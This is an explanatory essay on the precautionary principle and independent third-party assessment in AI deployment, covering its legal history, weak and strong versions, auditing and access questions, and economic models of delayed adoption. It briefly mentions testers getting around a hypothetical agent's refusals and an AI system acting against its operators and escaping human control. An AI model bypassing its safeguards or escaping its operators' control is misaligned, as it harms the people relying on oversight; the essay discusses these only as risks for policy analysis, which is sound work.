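# The Precautionary Principle and Independent Assessment in AI Deployment

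## What the precautionary principle says, and who counts as an independent assessor

Under the precautionary principle, decision-makers should not delay protecting people from a serious harm just because science has not proved that an activity will cause it. Governments first applied the principle to air pollution and the sea, and later to food, medicines and chemicals. Lawmakers, researchers and companies now argue over how it should apply to the deployment of artificial intelligence, which is when a developer puts an AI system into use by the public, selected customers or its own staff. At that point, nobody may be able to predict with confidence what the system will do, and the company that wants to release it holds most of the evidence. People who call for precaution with AI therefore tend to call for independent assessment as well, in which someone other than the developer examines the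 system and reports on its dangers.

### From German air-pollution law to the European Commission

The precautionary principle began in Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, which also translates as "foresight principle". Officials were then preparing legislation on air pollution, according to Bourguignon's *The precautionary principle* (2015), a study for the European Parliament's research service. German law also has a duty to prevent danger, which applies once damage is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution also covers risks whose size, likelihood or cause is uncertain. The federal government made it a guiding principle of environmental policy in a 1976 report and again in 1986. According to the German Environment Agency's *Precautionary principle*, the state can act on plausible or serious signs of a risk without being convinced that the risk is real, and whoever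 is causing the risk then has to refute those signs.

The precautionary principle spread abroad partly through talks on the North Sea. In 1987 the governments around it accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances "even before a causal link has been established by absolutely clear scientific evidence". In 1990 they went further and promised to act "even where there is no scientific evidence to prove a causal link", though only against substances that are toxic, persistent and liable to build up in living things.

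The best-known wording of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, states that face "threats of serious or irreversible damage" may not use the lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures". The rule is modest because it removes only one argument for inaction, that the science is unsettled. States may still cite other reasons, including cost.

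A private meeting went much further in January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists gathered at Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation in Wisconsin. According to the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave the injured to prove their case. They wrote in a joint statement that precautionary measures "should be taken" when an activity threatens harm, and that the activity's proponent "should bear the burden of proof". They also wanted the process to be open and democratic, and to examine every alternative, including doing nothing. The statement had no legal force, but people on both sides of the argument still quote it.

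The EU's Maastricht Treaty of 1992 named the precautionary principle without defining it. In 1998 the Court of Justice upheld a ban on exports of British beef over mad cow disease, on the ground that EU institutions may protect health before the seriousness of a risk becomes fully apparent. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) sets out how officials should apply the principle. They first identify a possible harmful effect and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as they can. If the size of the risk is still uncertain, they may invoke the principle, and whether to act is then a political decision. Any measure should be proportionate, non-discriminatory and consistent with earlier measures. Officials should compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and revise the measure as the science develops. The Commission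 warned against aiming for zero risk, which it said rarely exists, and against using the principle as disguised protectionism.

On the burden of proof the Commission took a middle position. Makers of drugs, pesticides and food additives must do the scientific work to show that their products are safe before they sell them. For most other products, as EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary, explains, it is consumers and their associations who must demonstrate the danger. The Commission allowed regulators to shift that burden onto a producer case by case and declined to make the shift a general rule. (Makers of some AI systems have since acquired duties of this kind under the EU's AI Act.)

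### Four parts, two versions

These texts differ more in the thresholds their drafters chose than in their structure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives a general formula from the economist Alan Randall: if there is evidence stronger than some level E of a threat more serious than some level T, apply a remedy more potent than some level R. The question of who must supply the evidence adds a fourth part.

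The precautionary principle applies when there is a threat of harm, but versions of it differ on how severe the threat must be. The Rio Declaration requires a threat of serious or irreversible damage, while the Wingspread Statement covers any threat of harm to health or the environment.

The evidence of a threat can range from near-proof to bare plausibility. The Commission wanted a scientific evaluation first, but it told officials to consider the views of a minority of scientists if they were credible. The philosopher David Resnik distinguishes plausibility from probability. A threat may be plausible because it fits what scientists already know, or because something like it has happened before, even if most people think it will almost certainly never happen.

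The Commission counted funding research and warning the public as precautionary measures, so the response does not have to be a ban. It also said that deciding to do nothing can be a legitimate response.

Whoever bears the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and loses if it is missing. According to the encyclopedia, reversing the burden means that a company must prove safety up to some threshold, where previously its opponents had to prove danger up to some threshold. Critics often take it to mean that the company must prove safety with absolute certainty, which would stop everything, but the encyclopedia calls this a misconception. Who bears the burden also affects how much anyone finds out. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has pointed out that a company has a reason to run tests if it must show safety. If it may carry on until someone else proves harm, it has a reason not to look.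 Arcuri would have the two sides share the burden, with regulators offering some evidence of danger and companies disclosing what they know.

Writers on the subject usually speak of a weak and a strong version, which combine the four parts as follows.

| Part | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Serious or irreversible harm, weighed against what the activity offers | Serious harm, whatever the activity offers |
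| Evidence | Some evidence of danger, short of proof | A plausible route to harm |
| Response | Any measure worth its cost, from a warning to a ban | No go-ahead until safety is shown |
| Burden of proof | Mainly on those who want to restrict the activity | On the proponent of the activity |

Many positions lie between the columns. Bourguignon describes a median reading, in which uncertainty justifies action but does not require it, and actual legislation varies. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle in EU legislation* reviewed eight directives or regulations and seven court or council decisions. The legislation ranged from codes of practice based on good evidence of harm to outright bans based on much less. The court and council decisions were more consistent and followed the Commission's guidance more closely.

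The two versions can lead to very different conclusions about the same product. Suppose a company has built Tidemark, an AI agent that finds security holes in a hospital's software and writes the repairs. In trials, it closed holes that hospital staff had missed for months. An attacker could use the same skill, so the company trained Tidemark to refuse requests to write attacks. Testers then tried a thousand times to get around the refusals and succeeded four times. Nobody has used Tidemark in a real attack, and specialists disagree about how bad one would be.

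A regulator who follows the weak version cannot dismiss the worry just because no attack has happened. But she also counts the hospitals that criminals will break into while Tidemark stays off the market, and she looks for measures whose benefits outweigh their drawbacks. She lets the company sell to hospitals whose identity it has checked, provided that it keeps logs, reports every bypass and returns for a review in six months. Her colleague, who follows the strong version, asks whether the company has shown Tidemark to be safe. He decides that it has not, because four bypasses are on record, and forbids the sale. Her decision is a wrongful approval if Tidemark is dangerous, and his is a wrongful refusal that harms patients if it is harmless.

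Changing any one part can change what the two officials order. If the worst Tidemark could do were to crash one clinic's booking system, the harm would be too minor for either official to apply the principle. If the testers had found no bypass, and the only worry were that other models had failed in this way, she might ask only for incident reports, while he might still refuse approval. If the law allowed him to order something short of refusal, such as a trial in five hospitals, he might do that instead. How much the company must prove to him also depends on the bypass rate he will accept. If he accepts up to one bypass in a hundred attempts, Tidemark passes and goes on sale under the strong version too, but if he accepts only one in a thousand, it fails. Much of the disagreement between weak and strong precaution is about what failure rate to accept and whether anyone trusts the people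 who measured the actual rate.

Keeping Tidemark from hospitals also threatens serious harm, so the strong version would forbid the ban if it were applied to the ban itself. The philosopher Daniel Steel proposes a consistency test, under which a version of the principle is usable only if it does not also recommend against the precaution it recommends. If a version fails, Steel adjusts the evidence and the level of harm it requires until it passes. For Tidemark, this means someone still has to estimate the harm from both using it and withholding it.

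### Where AI strains the principle

Tidemark could threaten individuals or society as a whole. A faulty repair might expose the records of one hospital's patients. This is a threat to individuals, like a recruiting program that wrongly rejects a job applicant or a driverless car that injures a pedestrian. A criminal group might also steal a copy of Tidemark and use it to shut down a thousand hospitals in one night, which would threaten society. Another threat to society is that an AI system might act against its operators' wishes and they could not stop it.

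The two kinds of harm differ mainly in whether anyone can learn from the early cases. Both can be grave enough to call for precaution. A UNESCO commission proposed in 2005 that precaution should cover harm that threatens life or health, is effectively irreversible, is unfair to future generations, or is imposed without regard for the human rights of those affected. Harm to a single person, such as a pedestrian's death, can meet that definition. But harms to individuals tend to come one at a time, with a victim who can complain and a court that can award damages, and a regulator can watch the figures and correct course. The first mass cyberattack or loss of control may already be more than a country can absorb. The evidence therefore has to come beforehand, from tests and argument, which is why Resnik's distinction between the plausible and the probable matters a great deal for these harms.

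The European Environment Agency holds that the precautionary principle is most relevant where much less is known than unknown, and gives emerging technologies as an example. AI fits that description well, but the principle is awkward to apply to it.

One reason is that the most capable systems have no particular purpose. The Commission's procedure begins with a specific harmful effect of a specific product or process, and a drug regulator approves a medicine for a stated condition. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, may draft a contract for one user and repair software for the next. Nobody can list all its uses in advance, let alone the ways each might go wrong.

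AI systems also change quickly. To allow for uncertainty, toxicologists divide the exposure that proved acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to get an acceptable exposure for people. This method works only if people later encounter the same substance that was tested in the laboratory. But AI developers adjust models after release, connect them to new tools and rewrite the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that a conclusion that was accurate when the auditor reached it can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

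The Commission treated precautionary measures as provisional, to be tightened or relaxed as knowledge grows. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but after the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) or a thief takes them, copies sit on machines that no regulator can find. A check at the point of sale may in any case come too late. *The Conscience Fallacy (2026)* cites an argument by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that testing shortly before public release is inadequate because risk arises earlier, during development and internal use.

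Regulators of any new technology face a version of this problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma after David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are plain, too much depends on the technology for it to be easily changed. Collingridge favoured small steps and flexible designs, so that mistakes come to light early and are easy to correct. His approach differs from the precautionary principle, and it is hard to apply to a model whose weights anyone can download.

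Critics of precaution have proposed a rival, the innovation principle. In 2013, the European Risk Forum, a think tank with corporate backing, and the heads of several large companies urged EU leaders to adopt it. Under this principle, officials considering precautionary legislation should also take full account of its effect on innovation. The OECD's discussion of the precautionary principle also includes the concern that precaution can stifle innovation. The proposal adds little to the weak version of the precautionary principle, because officials who follow the Commission's guidelines already have to consider the costs of acting. It conflicts directly with the strong version, which excludes those costs until the proponent has shown safety. A separate formal theory addresses how much a regulator gains by waiting for better evidence.

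### Who assesses, and what they assess

Both of Tidemark's regulators relied on the same figure, four bypasses in a thousand attempts. How much they should trust it depends on who ran the test. A test by the company's own staff is a first-party assessment. A test by a hospital chain considering buying the product is a second-party assessment, because the chain has a user's interest in it. A third-party assessor is neither the developer nor the buyer, and may be a private firm, a nonprofit or a government institute.

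The case against relying on first-party assessment is familiar from other industries. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports that Rumman Chowdhury, then head of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told a Stanford workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", which can bias the results and make them hard to compare. Governments have a more commercial reason for wanting outside evaluators. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

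"Assessment" covers several tasks, and people can easily mistake a good result in one for a good result in another. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verification" to mean confirming that a specific claim is true. They define an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party does either or both to give others assurance.

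Testing a model is the narrowest of these jobs. An assessor may spend three weeks sending requests to a model and report that she found no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That finding is useful, but it covers only one version of one model, tested with the methods she had time for. She could have missed an ability that takes skill to draw out, and she would not have learned about a second model that the company had not mentioned.

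An auditor checks whether a company does what it says it does. This includes whether staff followed the company's own release rules, whether customers use the same model that the testers saw, who inside the company uses more powerful versions, and how well the company guards the weights against theft. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they call the peak of current practice, the auditor relies largely on what the company says. At the highest, the auditor could rule out deliberate deception. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for an engagement at the lowest level, a million dollars or more at the next, and several million a year for the top two. They consider one of those top two levels very difficult at present and the other infeasible. Tools are also scarce. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance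 of AI Systems*, find that few existing resources for evaluating AI address both how people build and deploy a system and the outcomes it produces.

Deciding whether a system's benefits outweigh its risks takes a judgement about values, which a test or audit can't settle. A tester can report four bypasses in a thousand, but someone must still decide whether that rate is tolerable for the sake of safer hospitals. The European Commission called the choice of an acceptable level of risk "an eminently political responsibility". A public regulator makes that choice for medicines after reading the trial results, whereas AI developers have usually kept it for themselves. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the industry's own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the same arrangement. Internal teams carry out the risk assessment, and third parties may confirm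 a developer's claims and supplement its expertise "where appropriate".

### What makes an assessor independent

An independent assessor needs to be more than a separate organisation. An outside firm that the developer picked, paid and can silence is formally a third party, but its report may deserve little more trust than the developer's own.

A company that can choose among assessors can choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this, along with waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. An assessor who depends on a developer's fees also has a reason to avoid findings that would lose the next contract. They ask for public disclosure of financial ties and, at their two highest levels of assurance, for payment from a source other than the company under audit. Many of them work for organisations that assess AI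 systems, so they have an interest in the field's growth, though here they are arguing for tighter rules on themselves.

The access an assessor has limits what she can find. With the least access, she can send the model requests and read its answers, as any customer could. With deeper access, she can examine the weights, retrain the model to see what someone else might make it do, or test a version without safeguards to see the worst case if they fail. To audit the company, she also needs incident reports, records of decisions and interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues propose borrowing a rule from financial auditing, that an auditor should draw an adverse conclusion when a company refuses access without adequate justification. In effect, this puts the burden of proof back on the company for whatever it withholds.

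Some findings would help an attacker if published. Canada's AI safety institute argues, in a paper summarised by the UK's AI Security Institute, that evaluators should be open about their aims and methods but withhold details such as test data on biological weapons or working ways around a model's safeguards. Withholding becomes a problem when the developer decides what to leave out. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant special access under private contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Some contracts let the developer redact the assessor's published report. Readers then cannot tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company, unless someone else has seen the full text. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators.

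The last question is who must act on the result. British and American government institutes have found safety problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. This is evidence that outside testing does some good, but it depended on the developers' willingness. A regulator with the power to refuse approval would remove that dependence. *The Conscience Fallacy* proposes another approach, based on liability, in which a developer that keeps its methods closed would have to show, for each reported harm, that its model was not the cause. The developer would bear this burden after the damage, rather than before the activity began as at Wingspread, and the prospect of paying would give it a reason to take a bad report seriously. California now penalises frontier developers that fail to report critical safety incidents, but it has created no new liability for the harm itself,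 so an injured person there must rely on claims available under older law.

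## When waiting is worth its cost: the theory

The strong version of the precautionary principle can rule out both an activity and the precaution meant to stop it, as with the ban on Tidemark. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) built a general objection on cases like this. Steel's consistency test is one answer. Other writers have tried to specify more precisely when a possible harm should outweigh the benefits of going ahead, and economists have worked out how much a regulator gains by waiting to learn more.

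### Risks on both sides

Sunstein accepts the weak version, which he calls "unobjectionable and important". He objects to the strong version, which he takes to require regulation even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that such a rule gives no guidance, because regulation creates possible risks too. A slow drug regulator protects patients from badly tested medicines but also keeps them from getting good ones. A country that bans nuclear power will probably burn more coal. Even the expense of regulation can harm health, since poorer people tend to be less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates that one person dies for every $7 million to $50 million that regulation costs, though he notes that researchers dispute both the figures and the mechanism.

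He gives the example of arsenic in American drinking water. The government was considering cutting the limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would cost more than $200 million a year. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would kill over 100 people a year. But the new limit might save as few as six, and on the most pessimistic estimate the spending itself would lead to about 30 deaths. The Environmental Protection Agency also worried that higher bills would drive people to private wells, where arsenic levels are high. Both choices risk deaths, so an official whose only instruction is to avoid possible serious harm has no way to choose between them.

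Many people feel that the strong version guides them anyway. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, attributes this to how they think about risk. They feel losses more keenly than equal gains, so a new danger troubles them more than a cure that never arrives. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and they focus more on how bad an outcome would be than on how likely it is. They also tend to look at one risk at a time and miss the side effects of controlling it. Sunstein concedes that officials can err the other way, by ignoring harms that will not show up soon, and that a precautionary rule may then do some good.

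Sunstein's objection defeats any rule based only on whether a harm is possible. It does not show that the harms of acting and of not acting are equally bad, and often they clearly are not. He would accept a revised principle that required decision-makers to consider unlikely catastrophes carefully and weigh the risks on each side. That principle would still need a test for when a possible catastrophe should determine the decision.

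### Gardiner's narrower principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a test in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). He took it from John Rawls, who had asked when it is reasonable to follow a rule called maximin. Someone who follows maximin compares the worst outcome of each option and picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In daily life this would be absurd, because almost anything worth doing could end in a fatal accident. Rawls thought the rule made sense only under special conditions:

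- The people choosing have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about what they might gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options could end in a way that they cannot accept.

Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic. According to the philosopher Jeroen Hopster, all scholars of the principle seem to agree on this.

With these limits, Gardiner's version of the principle avoids the paralysis that Sunstein describes. It does not apply to the arsenic decision, because officials had rough estimates of the deaths on each side and good reason to care about the money. They could weigh costs and benefits in the usual way. When the conditions hold, only the cautious option has an acceptable worst case, so the principle gives a definite answer.

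Whether AI meets the conditions depends on the harm. A regulator can count the crashes of driverless cars or the errors of a recruiting program, so for these the first condition soon fails. There are no past cases of human extinction to count. AI researchers give probabilities in surveys, but there is no record to check their answers against. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have a duty under international law to regulate AI. It treats the scientific debate on the threat of extinction as unsettled and says that opponents of regulation use the uncertainty as an excuse to do nothing.

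Extinction is also an outcome that almost nobody would accept, but whether it is realistic is more contested. Criminals already shut hospitals down by encrypting their files, so it is easy to imagine a stolen copy of Tidemark doing the same to a thousand hospitals. An AI system escaping all human control would be a larger step from what has already happened.

The condition about gains is the hardest for AI to meet. A patient with an incurable disease who hopes that AI will speed up medical research does not regard that gain as a small extra. If she would die under the cautious option, its worst case is unacceptable too, and maximin no longer clearly favours caution. But the condition is easier to meet for a modest precaution than for a ban. If a company delays a new model by three months and its customers keep using the previous one, they lose only three months of the new model's improvements,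 which they might well give up to avoid a catastrophe. Gardiner's principle could therefore support some delays and restrictions on the most dangerous systems without supporting a halt to AI.

That range is much narrower than advocates of the strong version usually have in mind, and some philosophers doubt that the principle works even there. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes Gardiner's claim to have captured our intuitions about the central environmental cases. It suggests that a handful of practices from navigation fit them better, and that these practices cannot be ranked from weaker to stronger. Martin Peterson goes further and argues on mathematical grounds that the principle is incoherent as a decision rule when stated precisely, as Stewart reports in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2025).

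People also disagree about why the worst case should matter so much. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two possible reasons. One is that we lack precise probabilities and should decide as if the true ones were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight even when we know how likely they are. Gardiner's first condition fits the former. Someone persuaded by the latter would want caution about Tidemark even if better data led every expert to agree on the chance of an attack.

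*The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) recommends cost-benefit analysis where damage stays local and people can calculate the risk from past data, since a miscalculation can do only limited damage. It reserves the precautionary principle for harm that spreads and cannot be undone. The principle would not apply to a biased hiring program, but it might apply to an AI-written computer worm. Cost-benefit analysis can also sometimes support precaution against spreading harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) points out that the costs of early measures, such as extra safeguards after a worrying test, often just add up, whereas failures in closely connected systems can cascade. How much this favours early action depends on how closely AI systems are connected to one another and to the rest of society.

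All of these approaches have trouble with dangers that nobody has thought of. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) represents such dangers by adding one unlabelled possibility to the list of known ones. The planner decides how much weight to give it and sets limits on how much better the safe option could do there. In one version of the rule, she chooses the safe option if its smallest assumed advantage in the unlabelled case, after weighting, exceeds the risky option's advantage across the known cases. The calculation doesn't supply these limits, but she has to state them to use it, so a critic can ask why she expects surprises from a new AI system to be mostly unpleasant.

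### Counting both errors

The innovation principle asks officials to consider how precaution affects innovation. In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kim Kaivanto (2025) argues that its weak form is compatible with the weak form of the precautionary principle. Advocates of precaution worry mainly about wrongful approval, while advocates of innovation worry mainly about wrongful refusal. In their weak forms, both principles require a regulator to account for all the losses from both errors.

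Kaivanto, an economist at Lancaster University, sets this out with signal detection theory, a method for making decisions on noisy evidence. A radar operator who sees a faint blip should raise the alarm more readily if a missed bomber would be disastrous, and less readily if false alarms are expensive. Kaivanto's regulator likewise compares the expected loss from wrongful refusal with that from wrongful approval. She should stop the innovation if the ratio of the first to the second is small enough, let it go ahead if the ratio is large enough, and wait and monitor in between.

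Regulatory sandboxes are designed for this middle range. They let a company test a product under supervision, in a trial of limited length and scale. The limits reduce the damage a wrongful approval could do, while the regulator and the company learn about the costs and change the product, the business model or the rules. The official who let Tidemark into hospitals for six months, with logs and a review, did something similar. Kaivanto's argument gives supporters of the two principles a common method, but they can still disagree about the costs they put into it.

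*Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2019 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, addresses the strong version of the principle. The paper, by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin, lists ten harms, including slower and more expensive development, less innovation, higher prices, lower economic growth and weaker national security. Several overlap, since more expensive development is one reason for higher prices. The harms are real, and in Kaivanto's terms they result from wrongful refusal. But the paper does not list the harms that precaution prevents, so it cannot show that precaution does more harm than good. ITIF's own recommendations include pilot programmes, accountability for algorithms and guardrails "where necessary", all of which a supporter of weak precaution could accept.

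In *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024), Bronwyn Howell argues that regulators developed their precautionary methods for older "big data" systems, and that these methods are a poor fit for large language models, which come from a different kind of computing. She would regulate particular applications case by case instead of attempting general rules. Regulators would then not have to predict every use of a general-purpose model. This approach would work less well for dangers that do not depend on any approved application, such as the theft of a model's weights, because the thief will not be using the model for the purpose the regulator examined.

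### What a regulator gains by waiting

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, explained why waiting can be worthwhile even for someone who has no special fear of risk. Arrow and Fisher considered decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A government that preserves a valley can still dam it later, but it cannot undo the flooding once it has. If the government expects to learn more about the valley's value, preserving it for now has an extra benefit, called option value, because the government can still act on what it learns.

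The same reasoning applies to an AI system. Suppose a system earns 10 in each of two periods if it is safe. With probability 0.1 it is harmful, in which case releasing it at any time costs 100 in all and nobody can undo the damage. The expected value of releasing it now is

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8.

An official who looked no further would approve the release. But suppose she will learn the truth if she waits one period. She then gives up the first period's earnings and releases the system only if it is safe, which gives her

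0.9 × 10 = 9.

Waiting is better, and its whole value comes from learning. If she waited and learned nothing, releasing the system in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, so she would never release it, and waiting would be worth 0.

The advantage of waiting is small here, and modest changes would remove it. At these stakes, waiting is better only if the probability of harm is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. A period of study that clears every safe system must also catch more than nine in ten harmful ones to be worth the delay. The lost earnings may also represent something more serious than money, such as the deaths that researchers think a late start for driverless cars would cause.

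If the company can withdraw the system and so cap the loss at 20, releasing now is worth 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 20 = 16, compared with 9 for waiting. A company that publishes a model's weights loses this cap because it can't withdraw them. Releasing now is also better if only real use can reveal the harm, because the company then learns nothing by waiting. In that case, releasing now is worth 8 and waiting is worth 0.

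Testing before release may let a regulator learn without delaying release or exposing the public to harm. Suppose a test is free and immediate, and the company drops any system that fails. A careful tester fails 80% of harmful systems and 10% of safe ones, while a lenient tester fails 20% of harmful systems and 2% of safe ones.

| | No test | Lenient tester | Careful tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings from safe systems | 0.90 × 20 = 18 | 0.882 × 20 = 17.64 | 0.81 × 20 = 16.2 |
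| Expected loss from harmful systems | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | 0.08 × 100 = 8 | 0.02 × 100 = 2 |
| Overall value | 8 | 9.64 | 14.2 |
| Chance that a released system is harmful | 10% | 8.3% | 2.4% |

The careful tester wrongly blocks one safe system in ten, but it is still worth much more than the lenient one because a harmful system costs five times what a safe one earns. If a harmful system cost only 10, it would be best to skip the test. A pass from the lenient tester lowers the chance of harm only from 10% to 8.3%. Yet a developer that keeps the earnings while others bear the damage would prefer the lenient tester to the careful one, and no test to either, which is the financial case for not letting developers choose their own assessors.

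### Acemoglu and Lensman: adopt slowly

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. Each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether the new technology will turn out to be disastrous. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, because a more capable tool does more harm when misused.

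In this model, people learn simply because time passes. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In the authors' numerical example, the probability begins at 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, the probability falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. A planner who wants the best result for society switches a sector over when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. If the new technology suits every sector equally well, her condition is

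N − O > pλη × [O/(r − g) + (d − 1)N/(r − G)].

Here N and O are the sector's output with the new and old technologies, and G and g are the growth rates of those technologies. The current probability that a disaster is coming is p, the yearly rate at which such a disaster arrives is λ, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η. The damage is d times the new technology's output, and r is the rate at which the planner discounts the future. The term in brackets is what the sector loses if it cannot switch back, which is everything the old technology would have produced plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

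As G approaches r, the last term becomes very large. This leads Acemoglu and Lensman to the surprising result that society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly if the possible damage is large. With fast growth, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay sacrifices little, while the damage from being stuck with the technology grows as it improves. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

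In the example, the old technology grows at 2% a year, the planner discounts the future at 4%, and half of the sectors that have switched are stuck after a disaster. The damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it grows at 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60. By the same formula, the first sector should switch after about 18 years in the slower case and 9 in the faster one, so adoption of the faster-growing technology should start earlier but finish later.

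These figures are illustrative and a poor guide to any actual timetable. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters. They also assume the two technologies start at equal quality, so the planner gives up almost nothing by waiting in the early years. That would not be true of an AI system that already did its job much better than the alternative. They say that the parameters are highly uncertain, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation or something else prevented misuse.

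The argument for regulation depends less on the exact numbers. Companies in the model adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. For example, AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies, which would then be among the first to use the technology when they should be among the last. A separate tax for each sector could correct this, but officials would need to know a lot about the damage in each. A single tax on all sectors slows adoption without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a simple ban on use in the most dangerous sectors, lifted once enough time has passed safely, can work better than leaving companies alone.

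### Gans: learn by using

Caution does not slow learning about a disaster if the disaster would become apparent at the same time however few people used the technology. Joshua Gans (2024) assumes otherwise in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his two-period model, people can discover harm only by using the system, and they are more likely to discover it if more of them use the system in the first period.

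Suppose a fully deployed system brings benefits of 10 in each of two periods and, if it is harmful, does damage of 50 in each. Without learning, deployment is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 20%. Now suppose the probability is 30%, but full deployment reveals any harm by the end of the first period, and the company can then withdraw the system. The first period has an expected value of 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −5. In the second period the system stays in use only if it is safe, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. The total is 2, so even a pessimistic regulator should approve deployment, because what she learns in the first period lets her prevent harm in the second.

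In general, with benefit b, damage d and a discount factor δ for the second period, full deployment is worthwhile when the probability of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb). (Gans's January 2024 draft has a minus sign in the denominator, but his payoff formula gives a plus.) Without discounting (δ = 1), the limit in the example rises from 20% to 33%.

If nobody can reverse the deployment, the prospect of learning more about the risk should lead optimists and pessimists to make more similar choices. A regulator who puts the probability of harm at 19% would deploy the system to all potential users if she expected to learn nothing more, but the prospect of learning should lead her to deploy it to only about half of them, to limit her regret if it proves harmful. Her colleague who puts the probability at 21% would otherwise block it entirely, but he should allow it for a little under half of them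 to find out more.

Gans calls the alternative "lab learning", in which people can discover harm without deploying the system. If the deployment is reversible, lab learning gives no reason to change how much to deploy at first. If it is irreversible, an optimist should slow down, much as Acemoglu and Lensman recommend, while a pessimist would have waited anyway. The two papers disagree less about logic than about where the evidence comes from.

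Each view fits some harms better than others. Gans observes that laboratory tests suit medicines and building materials, which behave much the same way outside the laboratory. AI changes how people behave, and testers may miss the results. A generative model might discourage students by making it hard for schools to assess them, or help them over time by giving them a personal tutor, and a short trial could not show which effect would be larger. The harms Gans mainly has in mind are of this sort, including job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. Learning through use is less suited to a harm such as an attack that disables a country's hospitals, because the attack would have to happen before anyone could learn from it. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that early adoption may increase the risk, a possibility that both models leave out.

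A regulator may be able to combine the two by deploying a system in stages. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) gives a formal argument for sandboxes whose limits widen as the regulator becomes more confident that a technology is safe and narrow as she becomes less confident. Only her beliefs about safety should change the limits. Her evidence might come from use inside the sandbox or from an outside assessor's tests, but in either case she must be able to refuse the next stage.

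### Jones: growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks a question that these calculations don't address: how large a risk of extinction should people accept for a richer world? He assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10% a year if all goes well, but that there is a one-time chance it kills everyone.

Whether to wait depends mostly on how quickly the benefit of extra income shrinks as people get richer. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing. On this assumption, people should accept a chance of extinction of up to about one in three. Stanford's business school describes a version of the model in which AI carries a 1% risk of ending the world every year. With logarithmic utility, people should keep using the AI for about 40 years, which also gives a total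 risk of about one in three.

A small change to the assumption makes people far more cautious. Jones measures the curvature of utility with a number, γ, which is 1 in the logarithmic case. If γ is 2, wellbeing equals a constant minus 1 divided by income. Doubling income from 1 to 2 then raises wellbeing by 0.5, and all further growth, even to infinite income, can add only another 0.5. People who already live well would therefore gain little from becoming fabulously rich, but they would lose everything in an extinction. With γ at 2 or 3, the largest acceptable chance of extinction falls to 2% or less. According to Jones, this caution holds even if AI makes growth explode.

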